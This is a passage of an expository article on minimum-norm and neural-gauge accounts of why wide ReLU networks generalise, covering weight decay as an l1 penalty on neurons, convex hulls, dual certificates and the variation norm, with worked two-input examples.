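# Minimum-norm and gauge-function accounts of neural network training and generalisation

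## What is being trained, and why might the size of its weights matter?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training searches for weights that make the function's outputs agree with a set of examples. In a big network, many settings of the weights usually fit the examples perfectly, but they can give quite different outputs on other inputs. Minimum-norm accounts are mathematical theories which propose that training arrives at a perfect fit with small weights, and that their small size helps explain why the network predicts well. Because many settings of the weights can compute the same function, the size of the weights is awkward to measure. A gauge function, a notion from convex geometry, assigns a size to the function instead.

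### The network, the loss and the penalty

Much of the theory concerns two-layer networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Such a network turns an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, into

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\max(0,\;w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

Each of the $m$ terms is a neuron, and $m$ is the width of the network. A neuron forms a weighted sum of the inputs using its incoming weights $w_j$, adds a constant $b_j$ (the bias), replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies by an outgoing weight $a_j$. When $x is a single number, the graph of one neuron is flat on one side of some point and sloped on the other, so the graph of $f$ is a chain of straight segments. A network that sorts inputs into ten classes has ten outputs. These share the same neurons, but each has its own outgoing weights, and the largest output gives the predicted class.

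The training loss measures disagreement with the $n$ examples $(x_i,y_i)$, for instance through the average of $(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$. Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a short way in the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Stochastic gradient descent does the same with a direction estimated from a few examples at a time. Weight decay changes the goal of the search by adding a penalty to the loss $L$:

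$$L+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(a_j^2+\|w_j\|^2\right).$$

Here $\|w_j\|$ is the ordinary length of the vector $w_j$, and the constant $\lambda>0$ sets the trade-off between fitting the data well and keeping the weights small. This version does not penalise the biases, but *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026), which analyses networks with a single input, applies weight decay to every parameter.

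Doubling $w_j$ and $b_j$ and halving $a_j$ changes the penalty but not the function, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. Ongie and Parhi (2026), in *Representation Costs in Data Science*, use this redundancy to argue that parameter size is the wrong measure of a function's complexity. They instead use the representation cost, the smallest penalty among all the networks that compute the function.

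### Why counting weights does not explain good predictions

A function interpolates the data if it fits every training example exactly. It generalises if it also does well on new examples from the same source. Interpolation does not imply generalisation, since a lookup table fits its entries perfectly and is useless elsewhere. To generalise, a learning rule must favour some fits over others, and this preference is called its inductive bias. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) explains that every learning rule, whatever its inductive bias, does little better than guessing on some source of data, even though a perfect predictor exists for that source.

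The classical way to supply a bias is to keep the set of available functions small. If the set is too limited to fit arbitrary labels, a good fit to real labels is evidence of a real pattern. A network's capacity to fit arbitrary labels grows roughly with its number of weights, so the classical advice is to use few weights.

Large networks break this rule and often predict well anyway. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One was a two-layer network with 512 neurons and 1,209,866 weights, trained on 50,000 images. It fitted all the training labels and classified 50.5% of new images correctly, which is five times the chance rate, though well below the 89% that a convolutional network reached in the same study. They then replaced the labels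 with random ones and trained the same network in the same way. It fitted 99.3% of the random labels and did no better than chance on new images. The network's capacity was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference in accuracy on new images.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network needs only $2n+d$ weights to fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs in $d$ dimensions. They choose a direction along which all the inputs have different positions, and sort the inputs along it. All $n$ neurons share that direction, with biases that make each neuron switch on just before one of the sorted inputs. The output at the first input then depends on one neuron, the output at the second on two, and so on, so they can solve for the outgoing weights one at a time. This construction does not ensure that the function behaves sensibly between the examples.

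Researchers disagree about how strange this is. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that a very high-degree polynomial with a heavier penalty on its higher-order terms also fits simple data with a simple curve and can still fit pure noise. Wilson also notes that many large language models do not have more parameters than training data, so the sharpest form of the puzzle does not apply to them. But nobody in this dispute defends the parameter count as the right measure of complexity.

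### The width experiment of 2014

Two years before the random-label study, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, had asked what happens if one simply keeps adding neurons. They trained two-layer ReLU networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with the images shrunk to 100 pixels. The training sets held 40,000 and 50,000 images. They used no weight decay or other explicit penalty, and they ran the training until it converged. (The usual classification loss never quite reaches zero at finite weights, so they altered it slightly for examples that the network already classified with great confidence.)

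On MNIST, 32 neurons were enough for zero training error. Each neuron has 110 weights, for 100 inputs and ten outputs, so the 32-neuron network had 3,520. The test error kept falling as the width grew further, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training examples, which for MNIST happens at about 455 neurons. By classical reasoning, the extra neurons should only have hurt, because they add capacity and cannot improve a perfect fit.

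Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether wider networks generalise better because they can approximate a complicated true rule more closely. They trained a tiny network, with 4 neurons for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and changed every label to agree with its predictions, so that a small network could represent the rule exactly. The test error still fell with width. They then changed 5% of these labels at random, expecting the wide networks to use their spare capacity to fit the noise, but saw no significant overfitting. These variants used only 2,000 training images, with results averaged over five repetitions, so they are evidence about small problems.

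Training on the whole data set with conjugate gradients, a non-stochastic method, gave almost identical results, so the randomness of stochastic gradient descent is unlikely to be the cause of the effect. Adding weight decay, with its strength tuned on separate validation data, improved the test error slightly, but the trend with width remained.

### Limit the norm, not the rank

Neyshabur and colleagues took their explanation from a simpler model, the same network without the $\max(0,\cdot)$ and the biases. This model is linear, with outputs $Wx$, where the matrix $W$ is a product $VU^\top$ of the outgoing and incoming weights. The width limits the rank of $W$, which is the number of independent patterns it contains. If $W$ holds people's ratings of films, for example, a low rank means that a few factors of taste account for all the ratings.

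There is another way to keep $W$ simple. A norm is a measure of size that is zero only for the zero object, doubles when the object doubles, and for a sum of two objects is at most the sum of their sizes. The trace norm of a matrix is

$$\|W\|_{\mathrm{tr}}=\min_{W=VU^\top}\tfrac12\left(\|U\|_F^2+\|V\|_F^2\right),$$

where $\|U\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $U$. The right-hand side is the weight-decay penalty (with $\lambda=1$), minimised over all the ways of factoring $W$. A limit on the trace norm allows any number of factors of taste but restricts their total influence. By 2014 researchers had found that this often suited real data better than a limit on rank, and it made the optimisation tractable as well. They still used matrices $U$ and $V$ of finite width, but only to save computation, and raising the width generally improved the predictions.

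By analogy, the object to study is a network of unlimited width and small norm, which any actual network approximates. A wider network can copy a narrower one by setting the extra weights to zero, so the smallest norm among the perfect fits cannot rise as neurons are added. If training finds fits near that minimum, and if a smaller norm means better predictions, this would explain why test error falls as width increases.

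Both "ifs" were conjectures. The 2014 paper reports training and test errors but no norms, and it describes the hidden measure of complexity as unknown. *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Li and colleagues, 2018) did measure trained networks, and found that the norm-based measures then in use grew with width while the test error fell.

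*Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning* (2019) offers a rival explanation of the width effect, based on randomness in the initial weights. Two networks that start from different random weights end up as different functions, and the random part of the difference shrinks as the networks grow. Consistent with this, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that the test error of wide networks approaches that of an average over 20 of the widest ones. The width experiment alone therefore does not show that norm is the cause, though the two explanations can overlap because, by the definition of a norm, the average of several functions has a norm no larger than the average of their norms.

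### A picture of the norm

For ReLU networks the counterpart of the trace norm is a gauge, which can be illustrated in two dimensions. A rubber band stretched round pins at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$ encloses a diamond. This diamond is the convex hull of the pins, the set of all their weighted averages. The point $(3,1)$ lies outside it, and the gauge of that point is the factor by which the diamond must grow to reach it. The factor is 4, because building $(3,1)$ from the pins takes a total weight of at least 4, as in $3(1,0) + (0,1)$. If we add pins at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, the gauge drops to 3, because $(1,1) + 2(1,0)$ reaches the same point with a total weight of 3.

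For a network, the points on the board are functions. The pins are single neurons whose incoming weights have length at most one, together with their negatives, and the stretching factor is the total outgoing weight needed to build $f$. Weight decay penalises this quantity, as the next section derives. The extra pins also show that "small" is relative to the choice of building blocks, since adding them lowered the point's gauge from 4 to 3 without moving the point.

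### Three claims

The proposal of 2014 runs together three claims that can be true or false independently.

1. Training with weight decay selects, among the functions that fit the data, one with a small norm.
2. Training without any penalty does so too.
3. Functions with a small norm predict well on new data.

Of the first two, one is an explicit penalty and the other is an implicit bias. Weight decay puts the preference for small weights in the training objective. An implicit bias is a preference among perfect fits that comes from the training algorithm alone. Zhang and colleagues work through the example of linear regression. Let $f(x)=w\cdot x$, with more weights than examples, and start gradient descent at $w=0$. Every step adds multiples of the training inputs to $w$, so $w$ is always a combination of them. Any other perfect fit differs from the one that training reaches by a vector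 at right angles to all the training inputs, and adding such a vector makes $w$ longer. Gradient descent therefore ends at the shortest perfect fit, even though the objective doesn't penalise length.

Results beyond this case are mixed. For matrix factorisation, Gerbelot and colleagues report proofs that gradient descent minimises the trace norm under certain conditions, and counterexamples where those conditions don't hold. For ReLU networks, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes theorems that establish a bias towards small norm without guaranteeing that training reaches the minimum.

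The penalty made little difference in these image experiments. The 512-neuron network of Zhang and colleagues scored 50.4% on new images with weight decay and 50.5% without. If a small norm is what makes such networks predict well, training must produce it mostly implicitly, without help from the penalty. Weight decay matters more when a language model has to reuse a limited stock of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the best setting for this case was 30 times the standard one. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut their measure of overfitting by about 70%. However, those are deep networks, and neither result shows that a small function norm caused the gain.

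The oldest claim is that a small norm means good prediction. Bartlett (1996) proved a version of it for networks of smooth, S-shaped units in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*. If the magnitudes of each unit's weights sum to at most $A$, the probability of error on new data exceeds an estimate from the training data by at most an amount that depends on $A$ and the number of layers, but not on the number of weights. This amount shrinks with more examples. Zhang and colleagues note that the bound does not apply to ReLU networks, which need separate theorems.

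Such a theorem covers the whole class of networks below some limit on the weights. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) say they know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to generalisation in the way that classical theory connects the capacity of a class to generalisation. They think talk of "simplicity" has made this gap hard to see. Wilson holds that such theorems exist, and that they prove a function generalises if it fits the data well and has a short description under a coding scheme fixed in advance. Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that these guarantees are tight only when some function that fits the data well has a short description under that scheme, which is an assumption about the problem.

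A generalisation bound based on the norm of the weights is informative only if weights with a small norm can fit the data perfectly. Random labels, for example, should force the norm up. Norms also can't be compared across different sets of features. Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a minimum-norm linear method and got a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. When they first passed the images through a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. They concluded that minimum norm is only a small part of the explanation of generalisation. But because the features differed, the result leaves open whether a smaller norm helps when the features stay the same.

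## Why is the penalised training problem a gauge problem?

Weight decay adds up the squares of all the weights, incoming and outgoing, while the gauge in the picture of the pins adds up only the outgoing weights, without squaring them. A short proof shows that the two measures have the same minimum for ReLU networks. To keep the formulas short, suppose first that the network has one output and no biases, so that neuron $j$ contributes $a_j\max(0,w_j\cdot x)$.

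### From squares to absolute values

Recall that replacing a neuron's $w$ by $\gamma w$ and its $a$ by $a/\gamma$, for any $\gamma>0$, changes the penalty but not the function. To see how small this rescaling can make the penalty, expand a square:

$$\tfrac12\left(a^2+\|w\|^2\right)-|a|\,\|w\|=\tfrac12\left(|a|-\|w\|\right)^2\ge 0.$$

So the neuron's share of the penalty is at least $|a|\,\|w\|$, by the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means of $a^2$ and $\|w\|^2$. The product $|a|\,\|w\|$ is the same for every $\gamma$, and $\gamma=\sqrt{|a|/\|w\|}$ attains the bound by making the two sizes equal. For example, a neuron with $a=8$ and $\|w\|=2$ has a penalty of 34. Doubling $w$ and halving $a$ makes both sizes 4, and the penalty falls to 16, which equals $|a|\,\|w\|$.

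Weight decay balances every neuron. At any local minimum of the penalised loss, $|a_j|=\|w_j\|$ for each $j$, because otherwise a slight rescaling would lower the penalty without changing the loss.

Now separate each neuron's direction from its strength, with $u_j=w_j/\|w_j\|$ and $c_j=a_j\|w_j\|$. The function becomes $\sum_j c_j\max(0,u_j\cdot x)$, and its smallest penalty over all rescalings is $\sum_j|c_j|$. This is the equivalence that Neyshabur and colleagues proved in the theoretical part of their 2014 paper. Training with weight decay has the same minimum as

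$$\min_{c_j,\;\|u_j\|\le 1}\; L+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^m|c_j| .$$

Relaxing the constraint $\|u_j\|=1$ to $\|u_j\|\le1$ does not change the minimum penalty. If a neuron has $\|u_j\|<1$, lengthening $u_j$ to norm 1 and shrinking $c_j$ in proportion gives the same function at a lower penalty.

A sum of absolute values is an $\ell_1$ penalty, which tends to remove weak terms altogether because the slope of $|c|$ has magnitude 1 however close $c$ is to zero. A squared penalty has little effect on a coefficient that is already small, because the slope of $c^2$ approaches zero as $c$ does. Weight decay is written as a squared penalty on weights but acts as an $\ell_1$ penalty on neurons, provided both layers are trained. If the hidden weights are fixed and only the outgoing weights carry a squared penalty, an infinitely wide network reduces to a linear method with a particular kernel, as Neyshabur and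 colleagues point out.

With several outputs, each neuron has a vector of outgoing weights, and the length of that vector replaces $|a_j|$. For a network without the $\max(0,\cdot)$, the penalty is again the trace norm.

### From absolute values to a stretched hull

The loss depends on the network only through its outputs on the $n$ training inputs. Stack these inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$. A neuron with incoming weights $u$ and outgoing weight 1 then produces the list of outputs $(Xu)_+$, where the subscript means that zeros replace the negative entries. Each such list is a point in $n$-dimensional space. Let

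$$Q=\{(Xu)_+:\|u\|\le 1\},\qquad K=\mathrm{conv}(Q\cup -Q).$$

$Q$ holds the pins, $-Q$ holds the same neurons with outgoing weight $-1$, and $K$ is the region inside the rubber band. The gauge of a list of labels $y$ is

$$g(y)=\min\{t\ge 0:\;y\in tK\}.$$

The claim is that $g(y)$ equals the least value of $\tfrac12\sum_j(a_j^2+\|w_j\|^2)$ among networks of any width that fit $y$ exactly.

*No network costs less than $g(y)$.* Take any network that fits $y$, write it in terms of $c_j$ and $u_j$, and let $t=\sum_j|c_j|$. Then

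$$y=\sum_j c_j(Xu_j)_+=t\sum_j\frac{|c_j|}{t}\,\bigl(\pm(Xu_j)_+\bigr),$$

with the sign of $c_j$ in front of each point. The fractions $|c_j|/t$ are non-negative and add up to 1, so the last sum is a weighted average of points in $Q\cup-Q$ and lies in $K$. Hence $y\in tK$ and $g(y)\le t$. By the inequality of means, $t$ is at most the network's penalty.

*Some network costs no more than $g(y)$.* Let $t=g(y)$. Since $y\in tK$, there are directions $u_j$ of length at most 1, signs $s_j=\pm1$ and fractions $\theta_j\geq 0$ that add up to 1, with $y=t\sum_j\theta_j s_j(Xu_j)_+$. Build a network with

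$$a_j=s_j\sqrt{t\theta_j},\qquad w_j=\sqrt{t\theta_j}\;u_j .$$

On the training inputs neuron $j$ produces $t\theta_js_j(Xu_j)_+$, so the network fits $y$. Its penalty is $\tfrac12\sum_j t\theta_j(1+\|u_j\|^2)$, which is at most $\sum_jt\theta_j=t$.

Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, called $g$ the "neural gauge". It measures a list of $n$ labels, and the next section covers the corresponding norm on whole functions.

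The penalised problem follows at once. If $z$ stands for the network's outputs on the training inputs, then training a wide enough network with weight decay amounts to

$$\min_{z}\;L(z)+\lambda\,g(z).$$

The original problem is not convex in the weights, because they multiply one another. The new problem is convex in $z$ whenever the loss is, because $g$ is convex. This follows from two properties of $g$. First, placing a network that fits $y$ beside one that fits $y'$ gives a network that fits $y+y'$, and the penalties add, so $g(y+y')\le g(y)+g(y')$. Second, multiplying every outgoing strength $c_j$ by $t>0$ multiplies both the outputs and the penalty by $t$, so $g(ty)=t\,g(y)$. Convexity doesn't make $g$ easy to compute. Pilanci and Ergen derived a finite convex programme for computing it, which is described in the later section on algorithms.

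Some label vectors $y$ have no finite gauge because no multiple of $K$ contains them. For example, a network without biases satisfies $f(2x)=2f(x)$ for every input $x$, so $y$ has no finite gauge if the data contain both $x$ and $2x$ and the second label is not twice the first.

### How many neurons the minimum needs

Although the proof allowed any width, the minimum needs at most $n$ neurons, by Carathéodory's theorem, a standard result on convex sets. Suppose a network fits $y$ with more than $n$ neurons, and let $q_j$ be the point $\pm(Xu_j)_+$, so that $y=\sum_j|c_j|q_j$. More than $n$ points in $n$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so there are numbers $\delta_j$, not all zero, with $\sum_j\delta_jq_j=0$. Adding the same multiple of $\delta_j$ to each $|c_j|$ leaves the fit unchanged, and in one of the two directions the total $\sum_j|c_j|$ does not rise. We can move in that direction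 until some $|c_j|$ reaches zero, delete that neuron, and repeat until at most $n$ neurons remain.

So $n$ neurons always suffice. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) states this bound, while other papers give $n+1$, which the theorem gives for an arbitrary point of a convex hull in $n$ dimensions. Extra neurons beyond this width cannot lower the minimum penalty. For a network with several outputs, the bound is $n$ times the number of outputs, so with 50,000 digits and ten classes the minimum could in principle keep falling until the network has 500,000 neurons.

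The bound also explains an equivalence that Neyshabur and colleagues emphasise. In an infinitely wide network with a fixed neuron for every direction $u$, training chooses only the neurons' strengths. Ordinary training instead adjusts the directions of a limited number of neurons. The two problems have the same minimum once the ordinary network's width exceeds $n$.

### Two inputs, worked out

Suppose the inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A neuron with direction $u=(u_1,u_2)$ then outputs $\max(0,u_1)$ and $\max(0,u_2)$, so $Q$ is the quarter of the unit disc where both coordinates are non-negative, and $-Q$ is the opposite quarter.

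The boundary of the hull $K$ of the two quarters follows the circle from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, runs straight to $(-1,0)$, follows the circle again to $(0,-1)$, and runs straight back to $(1,0)$. So $K$ is a disc with two opposite quarters cut back to triangles. Its boundary is round where the two outputs have the same sign and straight where they have opposite signs.

Let the labels be $(3,4)$. This point is at distance 5 from the origin, in a direction where the hull's boundary is an arc of the unit circle, so the hull must grow by a factor of 5 to reach it. A single neuron fits both labels, with $u=(3/5,\,4/5)$ and $c=5$. After balancing, the outgoing weight is $\sqrt5$, the incoming weights have length $\sqrt5$, and the penalty is $\tfrac12(5+5)=5$. Fitting each label with its own neuron would give a penalty of $3+4=7$.

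If the labels change to $(3,-4)$, one neuron cannot fit them, because its outputs on the two inputs never have opposite signs. The neuron $u=(1,0)$ with $c=3$ and the neuron $u=(0,1)$ with $c=-4$ together fit them with a total penalty of 7. In the picture, $(3/7,-4/7)$ lies on the flat edge between $(1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, and the two neurons contribute $3/7$ and $4/7$ of this penalty. The penalty is 40% higher than before, although the labels are the same distance from the origin.

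The pattern extends to any number of perpendicular inputs of length 1. Ergen and Pilanci (2021) show in *Convex Geometry and Duality of Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that the minimum for such data is the Euclidean norm of the positive labels plus that of the negative labels. For the labels $(3,4,-5,-12)$, the minimum is $5+13=18$. Two neurons achieve this, one for each sign, so the bound of $n$ neurons can be far larger than necessary.

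### How to certify that a network is cheapest

Building a network shows only that the minimum is no higher than its penalty. To show that no cheaper network exists one needs a lower bound, and convex duality supplies it. Let $v$ be a list of $n$ numbers such that

$$|v\cdot(Xu)_+|\le 1\quad\text{for every } u \text{ with } \|u\|\le1 .$$

The lists with this property form the polar set of $Q\cup-Q$. If a network fits $y$, then

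$$v\cdot y=\sum_jc_j\;v\cdot(Xu_j)_+\;\le\;\sum_j|c_j| .$$

Every $v$ in the polar set therefore gives a lower bound, $v\cdot y$, on the penalty of every network that fits $y$.

The best of these bounds is exact. For $y\neq0$ with a finite gauge, the point $y/g(y)$ lies on the edge of $K$, and a convex set has a supporting hyperplane at each such point, meaning a flat surface that touches the set there and leaves all of it on one side. We can scale $v$ so that this surface is $\{q:v\cdot q=1\}$. Since $K$ is symmetric about the origin, $v$ is then in the polar set, and $v\cdot y=g(y)$. In short,

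$$g(y)=\max\{v\cdot y:\;v\text{ in the polar set}\},$$

and a $v$ that attains the maximum is a dual certificate. Pilanci and Ergen prove that this duality has no gap for networks of finite width, provided that the width reaches a critical number no larger than $n+1$.

For the labels $(3,4)$ the certificate is $v=(3/5,4/5)$. Both $v$ and the longest point of $Q$ have length 1, so $v\cdot(Xu)_+$ never exceeds 1, and $v\cdot y=9/5+16/5=5$, which matches the one-neuron network. For $(3,-4)$ the certificate is $v=(1,-1)$. Then $v\cdot(Xu)_+=\max(0,u_1)-\max(0,u_2)$, which lies between $-1$ and 1, and $v\cdot y=3+4=7$. The same certificate works for every pair of labels with a positive first entry and a negative second one, because it describes the whole flat edge.

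A certificate also shows which neurons an optimal network can contain. If the total penalty equals $v\cdot y$, the inequality above must be an equality term by term, so $|v\cdot(Xu_j)_+|=1$ for every neuron in use. *Global Optimality in Tensor Factorization, Deep Learning, and Beyond* (Haeffele and Vidal, 2015) proves that a network is optimal for its outputs exactly when some $v$ in the polar set passes this test. With $v=(1,-1)$, only the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ pass, so the two-neuron network is the only optimal one. The test also rules out the network that fits $(3,4)$ with separate neurons and a penalty of 7. That network would require $v=(1,1)$, but the direction halfway between its neurons gives $v\cdot(Xu)_+=\sqrt2$, which exceeds the limit of 1.

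### What happens as the penalty vanishes

With $\lambda>0$ the trained network doesn't fit the labels exactly, since allowing a small error can reduce the penalty. Let the loss be half the sum of squared errors. In the two-input example with labels $(3,4)$, the best outputs are $(1-\lambda/5)(3,4)$ up to $\lambda=5$, where the network becomes zero. At $\lambda=1$ they are $(2.4,3.2)$. With labels $(3,-4)$, the best outputs are $(3-\lambda,-4+\lambda)$ up to $\lambda=3$, where the positive neuron disappears and the negative one remains, as happens with an $\ell_1$ penalty.

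The errors remaining at $\lambda=1$, $(0.6,0.8)$ in the first case and $(1,-1)$ in the second, are the two certificates. In general, for this loss, the training errors divided by $\lambda$ form a certificate for the network's outputs.

As $\lambda$ shrinks, the trained network approaches the cheapest perfect fit. To see why, let $z_\lambda$ be the best outputs at strength $\lambda$. An exact fit is one of the candidates, with a total cost of $\lambda g(y)$, so

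$$\tfrac12\|z_\lambda-y\|^2+\lambda g(z_\lambda)\le\lambda g(y).$$

The first term on the left shows that the squared distance from $z_\lambda$ to $y$ is at most $2\lambda g(y)$, which goes to zero as $\lambda$ does. The second shows that $g(z_\lambda)$ never exceeds $g(y)$. Since $K$ is closed, the gauge of points approaching $y$ cannot stay below $g(y)$ by a fixed amount, so $g(z_\lambda)$ tends to $g(y)$. In the limit, the penalty only breaks ties among perfect fits, in favour of one with the smallest gauge. Training with $\lambda=0$ is different, because only an implicit bias can break the ties.

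### Why the penalty must match the neuron

Not every penalty that keeps weights small leads to the same result. We can show this by fixing a neuron's strength $c=|a|\,\|w\|$, rescaling its weights to minimise the penalty, and then replacing the neuron with $k$ identical copies of strength $c/k$. Neither change alters the function.

| Penalty on one neuron | Lowest cost at strength $c$ | Cost after splitting into $k$ copies |
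|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12(a^2+\lVert w\rVert^2)$ | $c$ | $c$ |
| $\lvert a\rvert+\lVert w\rVert$ | $2\sqrt c$ | $2\sqrt{kc}$ |
| $\tfrac12(a^4+\lVert w\rVert^4)$ | $c^2$ | $c^2/k$ |

Splitting a neuron into copies makes no difference under weight decay. It increases the unsquared penalty, and the smallest such penalty needed to fit a set of labels is not a convex function of the labels. With the two inputs above, fitting the labels $(4,0)$ requires a penalty of 4, as does fitting $(0,-4)$. Their midpoint, $(2,-2)$, requires two neurons and a penalty of $4\sqrt2\approx5.7$, but convexity would allow at most 4.

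The fourth-power penalty fails in the opposite direction. Splitting a neuron into more and more copies reduces its penalty toward zero, so in a wide enough network every function the network can compute has a penalty near zero. At a fixed width the penalty still has some effect, but it depends on the number of neurons as well as on the function.

The general condition is that a neuron's output and its penalty have the same degree of homogeneity. A quantity has degree $p$ if multiplying all of the neuron's weights by $\alpha>0$ multiplies the quantity by $\alpha^p$. The output of a ReLU neuron has degree 2, one for the incoming weights and one for the outgoing weight, and so does the sum of its squared weights. When the degrees match, scaling the weights to double a neuron's output also doubles its penalty. Haeffele and Vidal prove that, for any matching degree, the smallest total penalty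 needed to produce given outputs is a convex function of those outputs and is the gauge of a convex hull.

Matching degrees are not enough. A penalty on $a^2$ alone also has degree 2, but shrinking $a$ and enlarging $w$ can make it negligible without changing the neuron's output. Haeffele and Vidal exclude such cases by requiring that each non-zero output of a neuron have a minimum penalty, and that this minimum be positive.

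The unsquared penalty still leads to a different kind of gauge. Ongie and Parhi prove that if scaling a function by $\alpha$ scales its representation cost by $|\alpha|^p$, then the cost raised to the power $1/p$ is a gauge. For the unsquared penalty, $p=\tfrac12$, so the square of the cost is a gauge. The set that defines this gauge contains the line segment from the origin to each of its points, but it need not be convex. The mismatch removes the convexity, and with it the dual certificates.

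### Other norms, biases and activations

**An $\ell_1$ norm on the incoming weights.** The derivation doesn't require $\|w\|$ to be the ordinary length. With $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the penalty $\tfrac12(a^2+\|w\|_1^2)$ leads to the same gauge with a different set of pins. In the two-input example, $Q$ shrinks from a quarter disc to a triangle, and the hull becomes the diamond of the previous section. The labels $(3,4)$ now require a penalty of 7, the same as $(3,-4)$, so sharing a neuron no longer lowers the penalty. Bach uses such an $\ell_1$ norm to select a few relevant inputs out of many. An ordinary $\ell_1$ penalty on every weight, $|a|+\|w\|_1$, instead has degree 1, so it behaves like the unsquared penalty in the table.

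**Penalised biases.** A bias is the incoming weight of an extra input that always equals 1. If weight decay applies to it too, the derivation holds with $d+1$ inputs in place of $d$, and Pilanci and Ergen handle biases this way in their experiments. The penalty then depends on where the origin is. With a single input, the neuron $\max(0,x-r)$ has penalty $\sqrt{1+r^2}$, which is 1 at $r=0$ and about 3.2 at $r=3$. Shifting all the data sideways therefore changes which fit has the smallest penalty.

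If the biases are not penalised, the rescaling argument still works, with $b_j$ scaled along with $w_j$, and Ergen and Pilanci derive the $\ell_1$ form in this setting. But the set $Q$ is now unbounded in the direction of constant vectors, because a neuron with a tiny outgoing weight and a huge bias can produce a constant with almost no penalty. Adding the same constant to every label therefore leaves the gauge unchanged. There may also be no network that attains the minimum. For example, non-zero constant labels have gauge zero, but a network with zero penalty outputs zero and so doesn't fit them. In the dual problem, the entries of every certificate must sum to zero.

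**Other activations.** Any activation with $\phi(\gamma s)=\gamma\phi(s)$ for $\gamma>0$ can replace the ReLU. *The Convex Landscape of Neural Networks* (Ergen and Pilanci, 2023) covers the absolute value and the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope instead of zero on the negative side, and allows any convex loss. The argument fails for the squared ReLU. The neuron's output then has degree 3 in its weights, and the weight-decay penalty for a neuron of strength $c=|a|\,\|w\|^2$ is proportional to $c^{2/3}$, which is not convex. Penalising the cubes of $|a|$ and $\|w\|$ instead restores convexity.

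With an S-shaped activation such as tanh, doubling the incoming weights changes the shape of the neuron's response, and no change to the outgoing weight can undo that. The first step of the derivation therefore fails, and weight decay does not reduce to an $\ell_1$ penalty. One can still put an $\ell_1$ penalty directly on the outgoing weights, and the geometry of the hull then still applies.

### How the equivalence emerged

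The direct penalty came first, in *Convex Neural Networks* (2006), where Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues worked with sign and tanh units. They observed that if a network contains every possible hidden unit, only the outgoing weights remain to be learned, and training becomes a convex problem with a very large or infinite number of variables. With an $\ell_1$ penalty and the hinge loss, a standard loss for classification, they proved that a network with $n+1$ units attains the minimum. They also gave a procedure that adds one unit at a time and stops when every unit's outputs have an inner product with the current errors of at most $\lambda$ in absolute value. This is equivalent to the errors, divided by $\lambda$, lying in the polar set.

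*L1 Regularization in Infinite Dimensional Feature Spaces* (Rosset, Swirszcz and colleagues, 2007) studied $\ell_1$ penalties over infinite collections of features in general, and later papers credit it with the bound of $n+1$ features. This line of work did not address ordinary weight decay until 2014, when Neyshabur and colleagues combined the rescaling of ReLU neurons with the earlier convex formulation.

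Bach analysed the same $\ell_1$ problem for ReLUs and their powers, and connected it with the variation norm already studied in approximation theory. In 2015, five years before the name "neural gauge" appeared, Haeffele and Vidal stated the gauge form for a broad class of models that includes matrix factorisation and ReLU networks. They used it only for analysis, because in general it was too hard to compute. In 2020 Pilanci and Ergen added an exact description of the polar set by finitely many convex constraints.

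## Which functions does this norm make cheap, and which does it exclude?

The neural gauge measures a list of labels, so it gives the same value to any two functions that agree on the training inputs, however much they differ elsewhere. Predictions on new data depend on the function's values away from those inputs, so we need a norm on whole functions. The representation cost is nearly such a norm. For ReLU networks, it is the least total outgoing weight needed to produce the function from neurons whose incoming weight vectors have length one. But it is finite only for functions that some finite network computes exactly, and these have finitely many linear pieces. A parabola therefore has infinite representation cost, although wide networks can approximate it as closely as we like.

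### Networks with infinitely many neurons

Write a neuron as $\max(0,w\cdot x-b)$ with $\|w\|=1$. The sign of the bias has changed from the earlier sections so that the neuron's crease, where it switches on, is the hyperplane $w\cdot x=b$ (a point for one input, a line for two, a plane for three). Suppose that all inputs lie within distance $r$ of the origin, and let $b$ range over $[-r,r]$ without any penalty. An infinite-width network replaces the sum over neurons with an integral:

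$$f(x)=\int \max(0,\,w\cdot x-b)\,d\mu(w,b).$$

Here $\mu$ is a signed measure, which assigns positive or negative weight to sets of neurons. A finite network is the special case in which $\mu$ puts weight $c_j$ on neuron $j$ and none elsewhere. The total variation of $\mu$ is its total weight, ignoring signs, which for a finite network is $\sum_j|c_j|$. The variation norm of $f$ is the least total variation of any measure that produces $f$, and the variation space is the set of functions for which this norm is finite.

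The parabola now has a finite norm. For inputs between 0 and 1,

$$x^2=\int_0^1 2\max(0,x-b)\,db,$$

and this measure has total variation 2. A network of $m$ evenly spaced neurons, each with outgoing weight $2/m$, has the same total and approaches the parabola as $m$ grows.

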